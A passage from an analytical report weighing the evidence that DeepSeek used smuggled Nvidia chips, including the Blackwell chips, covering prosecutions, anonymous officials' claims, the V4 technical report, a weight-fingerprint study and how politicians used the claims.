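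The charges in the Singapore case were about false statements to suppliers, and the authorities did not publicly name DeepSeek as the buyer. Even Singapore's law minister did not know whether the servers had stayed in Malaysia. Some press reports still linked the case to DeepSeek without saying where the information came from, and Tom's Hardware then used a headline about a ring smuggling Nvidia GPUs to DeepSeek. The link may be right, since American officials were already asking whether DeepSeek had bought chips through Singapore.

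The $390 million is a total for transactions, so it could count the same server twice, once when it was bought and again when it was resold. If it does not, and each chip cost between $25,000 and $37,500 as part of a server, the case would involve roughly 10,000 to 16,000 chips. That would be a substantial supply for any single lab, which helps explain why the rumour spread.

### What the cases say about the final users

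None of the published charges and pleas described here names DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance or another leading Chinese AI lab as the final user of smuggled chips. The March announcement in the Supermicro case refers only to customers in China. The December charges are more specific about the recipients, which according to Scribner included a conglomerate with ties to the Chinese military.

A company known to have rented chips from Megaspeed may not be the one in that description, since it may have legally used servers in Malaysia and had nothing to do with servers that went to China. A conglomerate could also buy servers for a part of its business unrelated to AI models.

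The complaint connected to Hao Global describes Yuan as an executive at the Virginia subsidiary of an unnamed Beijing technology company, Click2Houston reported. He allegedly recruited people to inspect GPUs and gave US authorities false information about where the chips were going. The allegations connect a Chinese company's employee to the shipments, but they don't show that his employer received the chips or trained a model with them.

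The absence of leading labs' names from the court cases is only weak evidence that those labs received no smuggled chips. Prosecutors can win an export case without identifying who used the chips, and they often leave out the names of people and companies they haven't charged. Brokers who sold to another dealer may not have known who the user was.

The Justice Department says that the defendants in Liaw's case and brokers exchanged encrypted messages about where in China to send the servers. If prosecutors show those messages to the jury at his trial, the addresses might identify data centres and their operators. Connecting a data centre with a particular lab would still require a lease or a service contract.

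### Which smuggling reaches court

Cases reach court long after the events. Hsu's shipment left in November 2024, and the public learned of his plea 13 months later. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors filed charges about ten months after the shipments of spring 2025, and the trial may begin almost two years after them. As of December 2026, the court record mainly covers 2024 and the first half of 2025, so the lack of cases about newer shipments is almost no evidence that smuggling has slowed since then.

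Prosecutors also need someone they can arrest. Hsu lived near Houston, and agents arrested Liaw and Sun in California. Chang and Shao have not appeared in court, and American police can't arrest a dealer in Shenzhen who has broken no Chinese law. The cases therefore probably overrepresent schemes that used American suppliers or residents, because a smuggler who bought servers from a reseller in Asia and never entered the United States would be much harder to prosecute.

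Allied countries can extend that reach. In August 2026 Taiwan indicted nine people for allegedly helping to forge documents to hide illegal exports of AI servers to China. They included a senior manager at Nvidia and two Supermicro employees, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026). These charges, too, are unproven. Several countries on the reported smuggling routes may have no law against forwarding a controlled chip.

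The cases share a pattern of front companies, false paperwork and stops in Southeast Asia. Dennis (2026), in *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*, treats four of them as evidence of a common route. That is reasonable, since press investigations have found the same pattern. But investigators who have learned to recognise one method will tend to find more of it, and Dennis notes that the responsible agency has little money for the work. Other routes could be common but missing from the court record.

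Only the parts of these cases that prosecutors have proved or defendants have admitted can be treated as a minimum for total smuggling, though people often describe the cases as a whole that way because so much smuggling stays out of court. The values in the table and Supermicro's $2.5 billion add up to about $3.4 billion. Guilty pleas with a stated value account for about $200 million of that, or 6 percent, and even this includes failed attempts. Sun's plea will raise the proven amount if the court attaches a figure to what he admitted.

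The best-established chip total is about 7,000, from the Hao Global case. That is about 1 percent of Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling through 2025. Courts have not confirmed hundreds of thousands of smuggled chips, and anyone who says they have is counting allegations as verdicts.

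## Unnamed officials and the claim that DeepSeek uses Blackwell chips

The court papers don't name DeepSeek as a buyer of smuggled chips. Most of its accusers spoke to reporters anonymously. In June 2025 an American official said DeepSeek had access to H100s. In December 2025 and February 2026 other unnamed people said it was using Blackwells, which the United States has never allowed anyone to ship to China. None published evidence. Outsiders can still compare what each source said with what they refused to say, and since April 2026 they have been able to check the Blackwell claim against DeepSeek's V4 model.

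### "Large volumes" of H100s

A senior State Department official made the June 2025 accusation to Reuters, and Air Freight News carried the story as *DeepSeek aids China's military and evaded export controls, US official says*. The official said that DeepSeek had access to "large volumes" of H100s, had "sought to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to evade export controls", and was trying to access American chips remotely through data centres in the same region.

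The official declined to say whether DeepSeek had evaded the controls and gave no details of the shell companies. The attempt may have failed, and if the shell companies never received any servers, they added nothing to DeepSeek's computing power. The headline nonetheless said that DeepSeek "evaded" the controls.

The refusal is also hard to reconcile with the claim about H100s. Any H100 in China in June 2025 had arrived illegally, so if the official knew that DeepSeek had large volumes of them there, somebody had evaded the controls. The official may have wanted to avoid accusing the company outright, or may have been counting H100s in other countries, which were generally legal to use remotely. DeepSeek was not on any US trade blacklist. The phrase "large volumes" is also vague and could mean a thousand chips or ten thousand.

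The three other sources in the same Reuters report said that DeepSeek had some H100s but far fewer than 50,000. Their statements don't support the official's account of how DeepSeek tried to get the chips. Nvidia maintained that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s, and DeepSeek did not respond to questions about chips or shell companies.

The official also accused DeepSeek of helping China's military and intelligence services, and said that procurement records of the armed forces and the defence industry mentioned the company more than 150 times. Reuters could not verify the records. Even if the official was right about them, they would not show that DeepSeek smuggled chips, since a company can sell software to an army without doing so.

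### The "phantom data centers"

In December 2025 The Information, citing six people with knowledge of the matter, reported that DeepSeek was developing its next major model with "several thousand" Blackwell chips. The sources said that smugglers had sent the chips to data centres in countries that were allowed to buy them, then dismantled the servers and brought the parts into China.

This claim is much more specific than the one in June because it includes a chip, an approximate number, a purpose and a route. Six sources are stronger evidence than one if they learned these things separately, but if they all heard the same account from one colleague, they would count for little more than a single source.

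The alleged number of chips is believable. If "several thousand" means 3,000 to 5,000, the chips would fill about 400 to 600 eight-chip servers. Chinese dealers had sold around 2,000 such servers in three months, judging by contracts the Financial Times examined earlier that year. DeepSeek's alleged Blackwells would provide about 7,000 to 11,000 H100e of computing power, less than 2 percent of Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling. The allegation could therefore be true even if the national estimates are much too high, and accurate national estimates would not confirm it.

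Gizmodo's *Nvidia* quotes a narrow reply from the company, which said it had not seen "any substantiation or received tips of 'phantom data centers'" built "to deceive us and our OEM partners" (the companies that build servers around Nvidia's chips) and then "deconstructed, smuggled and reconstructed somewhere else". Nvidia called such smuggling "far-fetched" but said it would pursue any tip.

Gizmodo noticed how closely this denial follows the details of the story. The denial doesn't cover a genuine data centre that later sold some of its servers, or a dealer who bought servers from a reseller and never set up a data centre. Nvidia described what it had seen and heard, but didn't say that DeepSeek had no Blackwells. The company had said in 2024 that it couldn't track its products after selling them.

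The scheme was also fairly plausible. The Malaysian broker in The Information's 2024 story had also rented data centre space to satisfy Nvidia's inspectors, and three months after Nvidia's statement, prosecutors accused the Supermicro defendants of deceiving auditors. Nvidia later shifted from disputing whether smuggling happened to disputing how much it mattered. It called smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*, and in December 2026 Jensen Huang conceded that it was taking place. Smuggling on that scale could easily include a few thousand chips at one lab.

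### Inner Mongolia

On 23 February 2026, a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its latest, unreleased model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026) adds that the chips were probably clustered at DeepSeek's data centre in Inner Mongolia, in northern China. The official expected DeepSeek to remove "technical indicators" that might reveal its use of American chips.

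The official would not say how the government knew this or how DeepSeek got the chips. According to Deccan Herald, the official said that US policy was not to ship Blackwells to China and that DeepSeek could be in violation if it had them. Nvidia declined to comment, and DeepSeek did not immediately respond. The Chinese embassy objected to "politicizing" trade and technology but did not address whether DeepSeek had the chips.

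The official said without qualification that DeepSeek trained the model on Blackwells, but described the location only as likely. The official also said the model had "likely" relied on distillation, meaning training on the output of American models. That accusation is not evidence about which chips DeepSeek used, since a lab can train on another company's output with any hardware.

Later accounts often combined the February claim with the one from December. In *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, a Council on Foreign Relations article by three of its fellows, Chris McGuire wrote that US officials had "asserted" that DeepSeek trained V4 on smuggled Blackwells. But the February official had not explained how DeepSeek got the chips, and the smuggling claim came from The Information's sources. In the same article, Michael Horowitz wrote, without attributing the claim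 to officials, that DeepSeek "likely" trained V4 on smuggled Blackwells. Neither fellow offered new evidence about the chips, so their statements don't independently confirm the official's claim.

### What DeepSeek disclosed about V4

DeepSeek released V4 on 24 April 2026, as Fortune (2026) reported. Its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes two models. V4-Pro uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters for each token, and V4-Flash uses 13 billion of its 284 billion. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens and V4-Flash on 32 trillion.

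DeepSeek named the chip it used for V3 and gave the number of chips and the GPU-hours, but the V4 report gives none of these, an omission McGuire called "notable". The report mentions hardware mostly in passing. DeepSeek tested a method for overlapping communication with calculation on both Nvidia GPUs and Huawei's Ascend chips, and published the Nvidia version of the code. The reported speed gains are for running finished models and for generating answers during reinforcement learning, so the passage shows that DeepSeek had both kinds of chip to test on, but not which kind it used for pre-training.

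The calculation used earlier for V3 gives estimates of 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP for V4-Pro and 2.5 × 10²⁴ for V4-Flash, together nearly four times V3's total. If the chips ran as efficiently as they did for V3, pre-training both models would take about 10 million GPU-hours on H800s. The table shows how long that would take on three possible clusters.

| Cluster | Time to pre-train both V4 models |
|---|---|
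| 2,048 H800s, the cluster DeepSeek disclosed for V3 | About 200 days |
| 10,000 H800s, SemiAnalysis's estimate of DeepSeek's stock | About 42 days |
| 3,000 B200s, a low reading of "several thousand" | About 61 days |

These times leave out post-training, experiments and the extra work of training on very long documents. Even so, DeepSeek released V4 sixteen months after V3, so it could have trained V4 either without smuggled chips or with the Blackwells that The Information described. The model's size isn't evidence for either possibility.

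One design change in V4 would make sense with or without better hardware. In V3, DeepSeek sent each token to no more than four servers to limit traffic between them, and in V4 it dropped that limit. Faster links would make this easier, but DeepSeek also rewrote its software so that more of the communication happens while the chips are calculating, and the report states that the new system can tolerate slower links.

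McGuire also pointed out that DeepSeek admitted it lacked the chips to serve V4-Pro to most customers. A company with tens of thousands of spare Blackwells would probably have used some of them to earn money, so the admission is some evidence against a very large secret stock, but not against one of a few thousand chips.

### The 4-bit numbers

V4 stores most of its parameters as 4-bit numbers. Blackwell chips have circuits for 4-bit arithmetic that Hopper chips lack, so some observers took the format as a sign that DeepSeek had used Blackwells. According to the technical report, DeepSeek introduced the 4-bit format only after pre-training, which largely undermines this inference.

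According to *DeepSeek-V4*, DeepSeek kept a 32-bit copy of each parameter during post-training. At each step, the software rounded the copy to 4 bits so that the model would adapt to the loss of precision, then converted the result to 8 bits for the calculation. DeepSeek could therefore "fully reuse the existing FP8 training framework", meaning the 8-bit software it already had. Hopper chips handle 8-bit arithmetic well.

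DeepSeek used the 4-bit parameters directly when the model generated answers during reinforcement learning. This saves time mainly because the chip fetches less data from memory, a benefit that doesn't require 4-bit circuits. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) describes running the smaller V4 model on an AMD chip that lacks them. The software unpacks the numbers as it runs, which slows it somewhat.

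Training in 4 bits is also possible on the older Nvidia chips. *Practical FP4 Training for Large-Scale MoE Models on Hopper GPUs* (2026) describes training a model with 671 billion parameters, the same size as V3, by imitating the format in software. The training used less memory and ran faster than with 8-bit numbers, and it converged about as well.

One detail of V4's design does suggest newer hardware. DeepSeek says that the component that picks out relevant earlier parts of a long text multiplies numbers "entirely in FP4" to save time. This is fastest on chips with 4-bit circuits, so DeepSeek probably designed V4 with such chips in mind. But it could have been thinking of other users' chips, or of chips not made by Nvidia. Anyone can download V4 and run it on Blackwells, and Wccftech's *NVIDIA Beats Everyone To DeepSeek V4 With Day-0 Blackwell Support* notes that the Ascend 950 chips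 Huawei planned for 2026 support the same format.

### Huawei's part in the training

Huawei gave a competing account of V4's hardware, saying that the developers had used its chips for some of the training, according to GDN Online's report of the launch. Fortune attributed the statement to DeepSeek and left out the word "some". Tom's Hardware wrote that V4 avoided the Nvidia supply chain "entirely" by training on Ascend chips.

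Huawei's actual statement is compatible with the official's. "Some" training could mean most of the pre-training or a few days of fine-tuning, and DeepSeek could have done the rest on Blackwells, H800s or both. Huawei also had an obvious interest in being associated with the model. Shares in the company that makes the Ascend chips rose 10 percent in Hong Kong on the day of the release.

A later experiment shows that Huawei's chips can do at least part of the work. A group that included Huawei post-trained DeepSeek's released V4-Pro on a cluster of at least 1,000 Ascend 910C chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*. The source was the city government of Shenzhen, where Huawei is based. The experiment makes Huawei's statement more believable, but it doesn't support the stronger versions in the press, because the group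 started from a finished model and post-training usually takes far less computation than pre-training.

McGuire emphasised that V4 was optimised to run on Ascend chips, reportedly at the direction of the Chinese government. If so, DeepSeek had a political reason to keep quiet about any Nvidia chips it had used, even legal ones.

### How much silence is worth

DeepSeek does not appear to have publicly denied using Blackwells. It didn't answer Reuters' questions about chips in June 2025 or respond immediately in February 2026. The training and infrastructure chapters of *DeepSeek-V4* don't mention the allegation. The denials in the December coverage came from Nvidia.

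How strongly this silence suggests guilt depends on how often an innocent lab would also have stayed silent. A simple example can show this, using illustrative numbers because nobody has measured the real ones.

Suppose that before V4's release a reader thought it equally likely that DeepSeek had or hadn't trained the model on smuggled Blackwells. Suppose also that a guilty lab would leave its training chips out of the technical report 95 percent of the time, and an innocent one 60 percent of the time. Out of 100 labs of each kind, 95 guilty and 60 innocent ones would stay silent. DeepSeek's silence would therefore raise the reader's estimate that it was guilty from 50 percent to 95 in 155, or about 61 percent.

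The result changes a good deal with the assumption about innocent labs:

| Share of innocent labs that stay silent | Chance that a silent lab is guilty |
|---|---|
| 30 percent | 76 percent |
| 60 percent | 61 percent |
| 90 percent | 51 percent |

DeepSeek had been open about V3's hardware, which is a reason to choose a lower share. But its detailed figures for V3 had not stopped people from accusing it of lying, and by 2026 it may have had the political reason just described. It had also kept quiet about R1's hardware at first, although it later said it had used only 512 H800s. Given that precedent, 60 percent seems reasonable and 30 percent too low.

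The result also depends on the reader's starting estimate. A reader who began at 20 percent would end at only 28 percent. Disclosure would have been more informative than silence. In the same example, 5 guilty labs and 40 innocent ones would name legal chips, so a lab that named them would have only an 11 percent chance of being guilty. DeepSeek could have weakened the allegation considerably by publishing figures as detailed as those for V3, but it chose not to.

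### The evidence that DeepSeek was expected to remove

The official's prediction that DeepSeek would remove the technical indicators makes the February claim hard to refute. The official would be right if researchers found signs of Blackwells in V4, but if they found none, the official could say that DeepSeek had removed them, as predicted. Looking for these signs doesn't test the claim if both results are counted as support.

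The prediction is reasonable, since a lab that had used banned chips would have good reason to hide them, but it makes a fruitless search weaker evidence of innocence. Suppose again that the odds start out even and that an innocent lab's model never shows signs of Blackwells. If half of all guilty labs left such signs, finding none would lower the chance of guilt from 50 to 33 percent. If guilty labs removed the signs nine times out of ten, finding none would lower it only to 47 percent. The chance still falls, so the absence of signs can never support the accusation, though it may be only very weak evidence against it.

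If the official had said which indicators the government meant, outsiders could have checked whether earlier DeepSeek models contained them and V4 did not. The location may be more useful. A data centre needs a building, electricity and staff, so satellite images or power contracts could show whether there is a suitable site, but not which chips are inside.

### A fingerprint in the weights

Technical evidence for the Blackwell claim came on 12 November 2026, when Unemployment Labs, a nonprofit led by former OpenAI researcher Will DePue, published *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*. DePue analyzed downloadable models from Chinese labs and found patterns matching Blackwell chips in six models released since April 2026 by DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group. Patterns in earlier models from the same companies matched Hopper chips.

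The method uses the random values that fill a model before training. Software generates them from a number called a seed. The chip does this in many parallel threads, and the number of threads affects where each value ends up. Hopper and Blackwell chips have different numbers of processing units, so the same seed can produce different arrangements on them. Training changes the values but leaves faint traces of the originals. DePue searched for the combination of seed and thread count that best reproduced those traces in each model.

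DePue also reproduced the match on physical Blackwell chips for two of the six models, V4-Flash and Moonshot's Kimi K3. A chance match is unlikely because so many values have to agree. The result for the older models is also reassuring, because DeepSeek had said it trained V3 and R1 on Hopper chips. Because the models are public, other researchers can repeat the search.

The case has gaps. Owen (2026), in *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means*, points out that the whole finding depends on the inferred thread count, and that DePue ruled out an AMD chip for only one model. More importantly, the traces show which chip created the starting values, not which chips did the training. Creating the values is a short job that a lab could do on one borrowed server before training the model elsewhere. This explanation is possible but a little strained, because engineers would normally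 start a model on the cluster that is going to train it. Unemployment Labs writes that the fingerprint supports "without proving" the inference that Blackwells also did the training.

Some of the coverage was less careful. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* called the result strong evidence that the labs had used the chips for training. That may be a fair judgement, but the researchers left that question open.

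The official expected DeepSeek to remove signs of Blackwells from the model, but if DePue is right, the company left at least one. It may have removed the signs it knew about and overlooked this one, or it may never have tried. Either way, the February claim has now passed a test it could have failed, so it is considerably more credible than when readers had only the official's word.

### Reasons to believe the officials

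Governments often have good evidence that they can't publish. American officials can draw on intercepted messages, informants, records from chip companies and the files of criminal investigations, and they may lose a source if they reveal how they learned something. One would therefore expect an official with excellent evidence to refuse to explain a claim, but an official repeating a rumour would also refuse.

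The February claim was also slightly embarrassing for the administration that made it, because a DeepSeek cluster of Blackwells in Inner Mongolia would mean that US export controls had failed to keep the chips out. People rarely invent stories about their own failures. But officials in Washington were then arguing over how many Nvidia chips to sell to China, and one who wanted tighter controls would have gained from the story. Reuters' source declined to discuss what it meant for DeepSeek's chances of buying H200s.

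The December and February accounts both say that DeepSeek was using Blackwells inside China for its next model. They would corroborate each other if their sources learned this separately, for example if The Information spoke to people in the chip trade and the official had read intelligence reports. But some of The Information's six sources could have been American officials, or the February official could have been relying partly on The Information's article. Outsiders can't rule out either possibility because all the sources are anonymous. The June 2025 report gives less support than it seems to, since that official was talking about H100s, a different chip that DeepSeek would have obtained through other deals.

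DePue's analysis is the first evidence about V4's chips that clearly doesn't depend on any of these people. It supports the claim that all the Blackwell reports share. As of December 2026, DeepSeek more likely than not used Blackwells to make V4. The analysis provides no evidence about the number of chips, the route they took or the data centre in Inner Mongolia.

The legal question depends most on where the chips are. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) mentions overseas data centres, where renting was generally legal until November 2026, as another way for Chinese firms to reach these processors. Stanciuc's *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* (2026) describes a further route, reporting that in June 2026 officials feared Chinese companies had bought the chips through subsidiaries outside China. A model trained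 in Malaysia could carry the same fingerprint as one trained in Inner Mongolia, so the claim that smugglers took DeepSeek's Blackwells into China, and that the chips are there now, still depends on the unnamed official and The Information's six sources.

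## How the claims were used in politics

Investors and politicians acted on claims about DeepSeek's chips long before anyone could test them. Some repeated the doubts that came with the original evidence, but within days others were presenting possibilities as fact.

### The fall in Nvidia's shares

On 27 January 2025, Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent and the company lost nearly $600 billion in market value, more than any company had ever lost in a day. The Washington Times (2025) described panicked investors selling Nvidia and other technology stocks because DeepSeek had reportedly matched OpenAI for a small fraction of the cost.

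Investors who sold Nvidia's shares feared that AI companies would need far fewer chips than expected. But if DeepSeek secretly had 50,000 H100s, as Alexandr Wang claimed, its success was a reason to expect more demand for Nvidia's chips. Wang had made the claim on television four days before the shares fell, but it evidently did little to reassure investors.

DeepSeek had published the cost figure behind the panic a month earlier, in December. It said that training V3 had cost about $5.6 million, not counting earlier research and experiments. Many investors seem to have noticed the number only after R1 came out, and to have missed what it excluded. Nvidia's shares rose almost 9 percent the day after the fall, although nobody had learned anything new about DeepSeek's chips. The fall shows how much money depended on which chips DeepSeek had, but it isn't evidence about which ones it had.

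At a Senate hearing two days later, Ted Budd asked whether DeepSeek's release might have been a "short sell play", a bet on falling American share prices, since a hedge fund owns DeepSeek. The witness, Howard Lutnick, said he didn't know but agreed that it was worth looking at, and neither man offered any evidence (Rev transcript, *Howard Lutnick Confirmation Hearing*).

### What Lutnick told the Senate

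Lutnick was President Trump's nominee for commerce secretary, the official who oversees BIS. He told one senator that DeepSeek had "bought tons of" Nvidia chips and "found their ways around it". He told Budd that he did not believe DeepSeek "was done all above board".

It is unclear from Lutnick's words what DeepSeek had got around. He may have meant that it smuggled banned chips, but buying H800s while they were legal was also a way around the rules, one that Nvidia had designed for its customers. Asia Times inserted "[export controls]" into the quotation as the thing DeepSeek had got around. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick Vows Stronger Curbs, Saying DeepSeek Isn’t ‘Above Board’* (2025) was more careful and wrote that he had "suggested" DeepSeek evaded the controls.

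Lutnick named no source, number or type of chip. Budd had said in his question that DeepSeek allegedly trained the model on older chips that complied with the rules, and Lutnick didn't say whether he disagreed. He used the case to argue for tariffs, telling Budd that export controls not backed by tariffs were like a game of "whack-a-mole" in which China finds a new way round each time. He had not yet taken office, so his remarks were an opinion and not a finding by the Commerce Department.

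On 3 February, Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, wrote to Lutnick and cited press coverage of his testimony. In the letter, which the Senate Banking Committee published, they called it "beyond dispute" that DeepSeek was "an export control failure". They wrote that DeepSeek had needed a large stock of chips, including H800s and "possibly" H100s.

The word "possibly" was justified, and most of their argument didn't depend on the H100s. They blamed the Commerce Department for leaving a loophole open for too long, which let Chinese companies stock up on H800s. This was a complaint about a badly designed rule, not about smuggling. But their conclusion was in dispute, because Dario Amodei had just published an essay citing the same chips as evidence that the controls were working.

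### The inquiry into Singapore

Warren and Hawley also cited a Bloomberg report that American officials were investigating whether DeepSeek had obtained Nvidia chips through third parties in Singapore. Politicians began to use the investigation as part of the evidence that DeepSeek had done so, although it showed only that officials were looking into the question.

On 30 January the leaders of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, Republican John Moolenaar and Democrat Raja Krishnamoorthi, wrote to the White House about chips and the danger of smuggling through Singapore. In April their committee published a report on DeepSeek that listed the Commerce Department's inquiry among its evidence. The footnote cited a Fox Business article whose headline said the US was "reportedly" investigating, a word the committee left out. The report also said Singapore had made arrests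 "immediately after" the January letter, but prosecutors there did not charge anyone until about four weeks later.

### The House report and its footnotes

The House Select Committee on the CCP released its report, *DeepSeek Unmasked*, on 16 April 2025, with a press release, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025). The last of the report's four findings was about chips. The others were about user data, censorship and copying from American models.

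The committee had its own evidence for some of these findings, such as a statement from OpenAI and Chinese corporate filings. It had no comparable evidence on chips. Every footnote in that part of the report cited a news article, a published rule, Nvidia's accounts or SemiAnalysis.

The committee's chip count came entirely from SemiAnalysis. The committee wrote that DeepSeek had at least 60,000 Nvidia chips and had ordered thousands more H20s. But the 60,000 already included 30,000 H20s, and SemiAnalysis had described at least some of those as orders, so the committee may have counted the ordered chips twice.

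The report's summary said that DeepSeek "reportedly" used tens of thousands of chips that were "currently" restricted. Both words were accurate, but "currently" was easy to misread as meaning that the chips were already restricted when DeepSeek acquired them. The H20s were restricted only that month, and just the 10,000 H100s, a sixth of the total, would have broken the rules no matter when they arrived.

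The committee treated Singapore's share of Nvidia's sales more fairly than many news articles did. It printed a chart of the sales billed to Singapore but added that goods shipped there made up less than 2 percent of Nvidia's revenue. It said only that the gap between the two figures "raises questions" about diversion.

The committee's worst mistake was about the Singapore prosecution. It wrote that the authorities had charged three people in connection with illegal exports of Nvidia chips to DeepSeek. The charge was fraud, and the authorities had not publicly named DeepSeek. The footnote cited a Reuters article, but even the headline didn't support the committee's sentence, since it described a fraud case that the media had linked to Nvidia chips. The next footnote cited the Tom's Hardware headline about a ring smuggling GPUs to DeepSeek.

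### How the wording hardened

The same day's press release listed the finding under the heading "Illicit Chip Procurement". It said DeepSeek had reportedly used more than 60,000 Nvidia chips to develop its model and may have evaded the controls to get them. But SemiAnalysis had estimated all the chips DeepSeek shared with High-Flyer, not just those used to develop one model. The Democrats' version, House Select Committee on the CCP's *Krishnamoorthi, Moolenaar Release Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), kept the word "likely" in the separate accusation about copying American models, while the Republicans' version dropped that word.

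Nine days later the committee published a newsletter, House Select Committee on the CCP's *The Select* (2025), that left out the doubt about the chips. The committee wrote that the report had revealed that chips "were illicitly diverted" to DeepSeek, which had acquired them "via shell companies and third-party vendors". The report had discussed middlemen in other countries in general terms but had not identified a shell company that supplied DeepSeek.

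Press accounts varied in the same way. Claims Journal (2025) wrote that DeepSeek "may have circumvented" the controls. According to a brief from the think tank FDD, *Probing DeepSeek’s Success, House Select Committee on China Opens Investigation into Nvidia* (2025), the committee claimed that DeepSeek had "illicitly accessed" the chips. Huot-Marchand (2025), in *US House Select Committee Report Accuses DeepSeek of Spying*, also described a claim that DeepSeek was violating US export rules by using Nvidia chips.

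In January 2026, Moolenaar wrote to Lutnick that DeepSeek "runs on advanced NVIDIA chips restricted from export to China" (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2026). The letter cited the committee's own April 2025 report, which had qualified the same statement with "appears" and "reportedly". The committee had no new evidence about DeepSeek's stock of chips when it dropped those qualifiers.

The letter did contain some new evidence on a different question. Internal records that Nvidia had given the committee showed that its engineers had helped DeepSeek train more efficiently. According to one record, V3 "requires only 2.788M H800 GPU hours for its full training". The Standard's *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by Chinas military* repeated the line. DeepSeek's V3 paper contains almost the same sentence, so Nvidia's staff had probably copied it, and the record is not independent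 confirmation of the figure. Still, they had worked with DeepSeek's engineers and apparently saw no reason to doubt it. The committee didn't doubt it either. It had earlier claimed that 60,000 chips were behind DeepSeek's model, but it now used DeepSeek's own much smaller figure to accuse Nvidia of helping too much.

### Did the claims lead to the H20 restriction?

The Trump administration's restriction on the H20 became public on 15 April 2025, the day before the committee's report, so law firms and journalists covered them together, as in Mintz's *House Select Committee Publishes Report on DeepSeek* (2025). Nvidia told investors that the government had notified it of the licence requirement on 9 April, a week before the report came out, so the report could not have caused the restriction. Officials said they imposed it because of the risk that H20s would end up in a supercomputer in China.

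DeepSeek may still have influenced the decision, because lawmakers had cited it for months when calling for tighter rules. An April Senate letter about the H20, published by the Senate Banking Committee, referred to the Warren and Hawley letter and the House leaders' letter of January. It also cited a news report of 9 April that the administration had backed away from restricting the H20 after a dinner at Mar-a-Lago. According to Nvidia, the government told the company the same day that the H20 would be restricted.

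Politicians applied pressure with DeepSeek in mind, but officials gave other reasons for the decision that followed. None of the published documents links the decision to a particular claim about DeepSeek's stock of chips. Smuggling claims would have been an odd basis for it, since the H20s in China were legal. Amodei made a better argument, that H20s were useful for running reasoning models and China could buy as many as it could pay for.

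The administration's decision in July to let Nvidia resume H20 sales makes it even harder to credit the claims with shaping policy, since nothing in the meantime had shown that DeepSeek had fewer chips than people thought. The House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) objected in a letter that again cited its DeepSeek report. In a separate letter, the committee's Democrats wrote that they had lost confidence that the administration was following the "rigorous, evidence-based" process that the law requires (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025). When the administration moved to allow H200 sales that December, the Senate Banking Committee wrote to Lutnick to remind him of his January testimony. The claims evidently mattered less to the administration than its changing view of trade with China.

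### The same evidence, opposite conclusions

People who want to drop the controls say the policy fails and costs American companies money. The strongest version of this argument doesn't rely on smuggling. DeepSeek trained V3 on chips that Nvidia had slowed down to comply with the controls, and its engineers made up for much of the difference with better software. The computer scientist Julia Stoyanovich told members of Congress that "people figure out a way to do things differently, cheaper, and better," according to NYU's *US House Select Committee report accuses DeepSeek of spying*. In May 2025, Jensen Huang called the controls a failure that had lost Nvidia much of its Chinese market and encouraged local rivals.

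DeepSeek succeeded despite the controls, but they may still have held it back, because the same engineers might have built something much better with 50,000 H100s. In a July 2025 letter, the House committee also questioned how quickly Chinese chips could replace Nvidia's. It cited an estimate by Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, that Huawei could make about 200,000 advanced chips that year. By comparison, China had reportedly acquired a million H20s in 2024.

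In June 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, made a different case for selling more chips abroad, to friendly countries rather than to China. He said people talked as though smugglers could carry these chips in a briefcase, but they came in server racks that were eight feet tall and weighed two tons, so someone could visit a data centre and count them. He had a point, since an inspector should be able to check a few hundred racks at one site in days.

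But a count helps only if the inspector knows how many machines there should be and where to look. Inspectors visited Megaspeed's data centres, but the public still can't tell what happened to 50,000 chips. Prosecutors in the Supermicro case say the defendants deceived the company's auditors. Many smuggled chips were in ordinary eight-chip servers, which are much easier to move than the racks Sacks described. If he is right that counting is easy, that is also a good reason to require regular counts.

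Those who want tougher enforcement cite the same smuggling reports. Export controls can be useful even if some chips get through. In 2024 and 2025 Chinese buyers paid premiums of roughly 30 to 50 percent for banned chips, which shows that they wanted them. In its report, the House committee asked for more money for BIS, rewards for whistleblowers, limits on remote access and closer scrutiny of countries like Singapore. These proposals would make sense even if DeepSeek didn't have 60,000 chips and the only proven smuggling were the cases in which defendants have pleaded guilty. But they can't do much about chips that were legal when DeepSeek bought them, which make up most of the committee's own list.

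Others argue that the controls work, and they often cite DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. He told a Chinese interviewer in July 2024 that his company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. He was speaking to a Chinese audience before DeepSeek was famous, so he had little reason to flatter American policy. The House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) later made a similar argument, using smuggling as the evidence. In a letter of 12 December 2025 opposing H200 sales, it said DeepSeek was "now forced to rely on smuggled Nvidia chips". The committee described this as having been "revealed" two days earlier, when The Information had published an allegation from unnamed sources.

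The committee used DeepSeek's chips in April as evidence that companies were escaping the controls, and in December as evidence that the controls were hurting them. Both can be true, since a company may smuggle some chips and still have too few. But if strong Chinese models, weak ones and smuggling all count in favour of controls, no evidence could count against them. The high prices and China's small share of the world's AI computing power are better evidence that the controls restrict supply. They don't show whether restricting supply is worth the sales American companies lose and the help it gives Huawei.

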